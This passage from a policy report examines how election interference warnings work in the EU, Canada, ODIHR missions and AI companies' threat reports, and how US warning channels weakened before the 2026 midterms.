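The EU relies more on platforms. Under its code on disinformation, fact-checkers and civil society groups can flag urgent content through a rapid response system around elections, and the platform decides what to do. Member states also share information about disinformation campaigns through a Rapid Alert System. These channels can work within hours, but voters rarely see what passes through them, and a flag's usefulness depends on how the platform responds. In Romania, some of the posts stayed up even after the electoral bureau ordered their removal.

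Investigators also need a way to report activity that is more than a single suspicious post but not yet a proven foreign plot. VIGINUM, a French government agency that detects foreign interference online, and the EU's diplomatic service use a category called the information manipulation set. Scala describes it as a group of accounts, messages, channels and other traces that seem to belong to one operation, even if nobody yet knows who is behind it. In Romania, investigators could have combined the dormant accounts that became active on 11 November, the instructions on Telegram and the repeated strings of emoji into one set. They would also have had to consider whether enthusiastic supporters had organised themselves, particularly as the accounts did not share internet addresses.

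Scala matches the response to the strength of the evidence and the size of the possible harm:

- Monitoring, documenting, briefing officials and preparing a public statement cost little and need only weak evidence.
- Notifying platforms, explaining a likely falsehood in advance and exposing coordinated accounts need more.
- Naming the culprit, taking legal action, imposing sanctions and disabling infrastructure need the most.

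ODIHR's long-term observation missions provide an outside view. They usually publish an interim report before polling day that describes the campaign without judging the election as a whole. For example, an ODIHR report before Austria's 2024 vote raised concerns about disinformation but otherwise expressed confidence in the electoral process. Such warnings can help voters see where to be careful, but they include no measurement to compare with later reports.

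### Reports from AI companies

Unlike fact-checkers, AI companies can see false content while people are still preparing it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets published it.

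In this case, OpenAI could link the stories through the accounts that produced them, whereas a fact-checker who read one story would have had little reason to connect it with the others. But some of the stories appeared before OpenAI made the operation public. A company also sees only its own users, and operatives can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company monitors them.

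The number of operations that companies report is a poor measure of how many exist. It rises when a company hires more investigators and falls when operatives learn to avoid detection, and companies choose when to publish and which cases to include. A more useful report would give the date when the company first noticed each operation, the date when it acted, and the number of people who saw the content. Outsiders could use the two dates to calculate how much warning the public lost.

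Changes in AI companies' safeguards may also be a leading indicator, and outsiders can test them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center repeated their image requests in October 2026, after first testing them that spring and summer. Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark to its images. Meta's assistant produced a fake executive order on voting by mail, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had improved, and answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas it had sometimes produced realistic fakes before. Such tests take a few days and can show that making a fake has become easier before anyone has spread one, although they don't show whether anyone intends to.

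The arrangements differ mainly in who decides and in what voters hear.

| System | Who decides | What triggers it | What voters get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's protocol | Five senior civil servants | A threat to the country's ability to hold a free and fair election | An announcement, but only above the threshold |
| Canadian research network | University researchers | A disruption to reliable information | Notices graded by severity |
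| EU rapid response system | The platform, after a flag | Urgent content that could affect an election | Often nothing |
| ODIHR interim reports | The observer mission | The calendar | A description of the campaign without a verdict |
| AI companies' reports | The company | Misuse that the company has found | A report at a time the company chooses |

None of the five uses a published numerical trigger like the running sum. Officials would still need judgment to decide whether a surge comes from volunteers or paid accounts, but with a fixed threshold they could at least be required to examine it. For example, a rule might require the panel to meet within 48 hours whenever the sum passes the threshold, and to record why it did or did not warn the public.

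### The gaps before the 2026 midterms

The United States weakened its warning system before the 3 November 2026 elections. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has helped warn state and local officials about foreign threats since its founding in 2018. *40 days to midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how the administration cut about 1,000 CISA staff in 2025 and took $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served election officials.

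CISA published a security plan for the midterms on 24 September, more than a month after the homeland security secretary had promised it. Minnesotans had started voting six days earlier. The plan covered hacking, insider threats and bomb threats, but did not name any specific threat from Russia, Iran or China. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, a Democrat, described communication with the agency as sporadic and wanted the government to restore intelligence briefings for election officials. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, acknowledged the cuts but said some services had continued throughout, such as free security reviews of the state's public websites.

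The main failure seems to have been in sharing information. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. According to CNN, intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the channels for telling election officials about them were at their weakest since 2016. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) also reports weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

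Members of Congress had somewhat better access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, described Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts at a press roundtable in October. They said access had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. But a member of Congress who knows about a false story cannot correct it at a county election office. A warning system should therefore be tested from end to end, for example by sending a practice alert and measuring how many county officials receive it within a day.

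Outside monitoring was also more limited because ODIHR had no invitation to observe. Voters depended more on companies, journalists and researchers, whose audits and ad counts were the most detailed public evidence during the campaign.

### What an alarm can cost

One objection to public warnings is that they lower trust in elections. After the Romanian ruling, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, raised a similar worry about annulments. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the commission's warning that cancelling elections too readily could cause mistrust of the courts and reduce turnout.

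Turnout did not fall in Romania after the annulment. According to International IDEA, it was 52.56% in the annulled round, 53.21% in the first round of the repeat election and 64.72% in the second, compared with 54.86% in the second round of 2019. This is weak evidence about trust, because people may vote in larger numbers when they are angry or think the stakes are high. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Romania 2026* reports that many people thought politics had shaped the ruling more than law had, partly because of the authorities' failure to act earlier on Georgescu's campaign violations and the court's sudden changes of position.

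These complaints concern the delay and the reversal more than the existence of a warning. Among the commission's recommendations, as reported in Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025), are that an annulment should not rest solely on classified information and that courts should state the violations and the evidence clearly. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* treats cancellation as a last resort. An earlier public warning, with the evidence attached, would probably have damaged trust less than the annulment did, though no country has tested the two side by side.

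A second objection is that a warning can help one side. Almost any warning about a campaign's information will embarrass someone, and whoever decides whether to issue it may be a candidate or work for one. In July 2026, President Trump warned in a televised address that US election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots, and that the Chinese actions in question involved legally acquiring voter rolls. By October, senior Democrats were preparing for the president to allege foreign interference as a way to discredit unwelcome results, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026).

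Foreign governments can exploit warnings too. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the term "perception hacking" for efforts to make people doubt an election, including by promoting false claims of interference. An operation that persuades nobody can still succeed if officials announce it in alarming terms. This is a good reason for officials to report how many people saw the content when they issue a warning, so that voters can tell a serious operation from a failed one.

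Setting the criteria before the campaign reduces the danger of favouritism, because nobody yet knows whom they will hurt. Criteria that describe conduct, such as unlabelled paid promotion, and apply equally to every candidate also help. These rules can't remove the danger entirely. Canada's five civil servants work for the government of the day, while independent researchers have less access to intelligence and may share political views with one another. Requiring a government panel and an independent group to publish separate assessments would make it harder for either to raise a false alarm unchallenged.

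Scala also warns against treating legitimate dissent as a threat. Angry supporters who post the same slogan on the same day look much like a coordinated network. If a platform deletes their posts because of a false alarm, it damages the freedom to campaign, which is part of what electoral integrity is supposed to protect.

The third objection is that alarms come too late, and evidence from Romania and the United States supports it. Running sums need several weeks of data, fact-checkers need time, and many Americans now vote before election day. But some responses take less time than others. In Romania, a week was probably too short for prosecutors to establish who had paid the influencers, but it was long enough for the electoral bureau to announce that accounts were promoting a candidate without the required labels and to publicly ask TikTok for an explanation.

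Staying silent to avoid these drawbacks is also risky. Once a country has a protocol, voters may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, even if the panel has found a serious problem just below its threshold. Regular bulletins, published even in quiet weeks, avoid this and make any warning less dramatic.

Choosing between these risks would be easier with a record of past decisions. After each election, the officials responsible for warnings could publish every incident they considered, when they learned of it, what they decided and what investigators later found. The record would need to include incidents that led to no public warning, because announcements alone can reveal false alarms but not cases where a warning was needed but not given. A single country would need many elections to estimate the error rates assumed in the calculations above. Countries that recorded incidents in the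 same way could pool their results and estimate those rates sooner.
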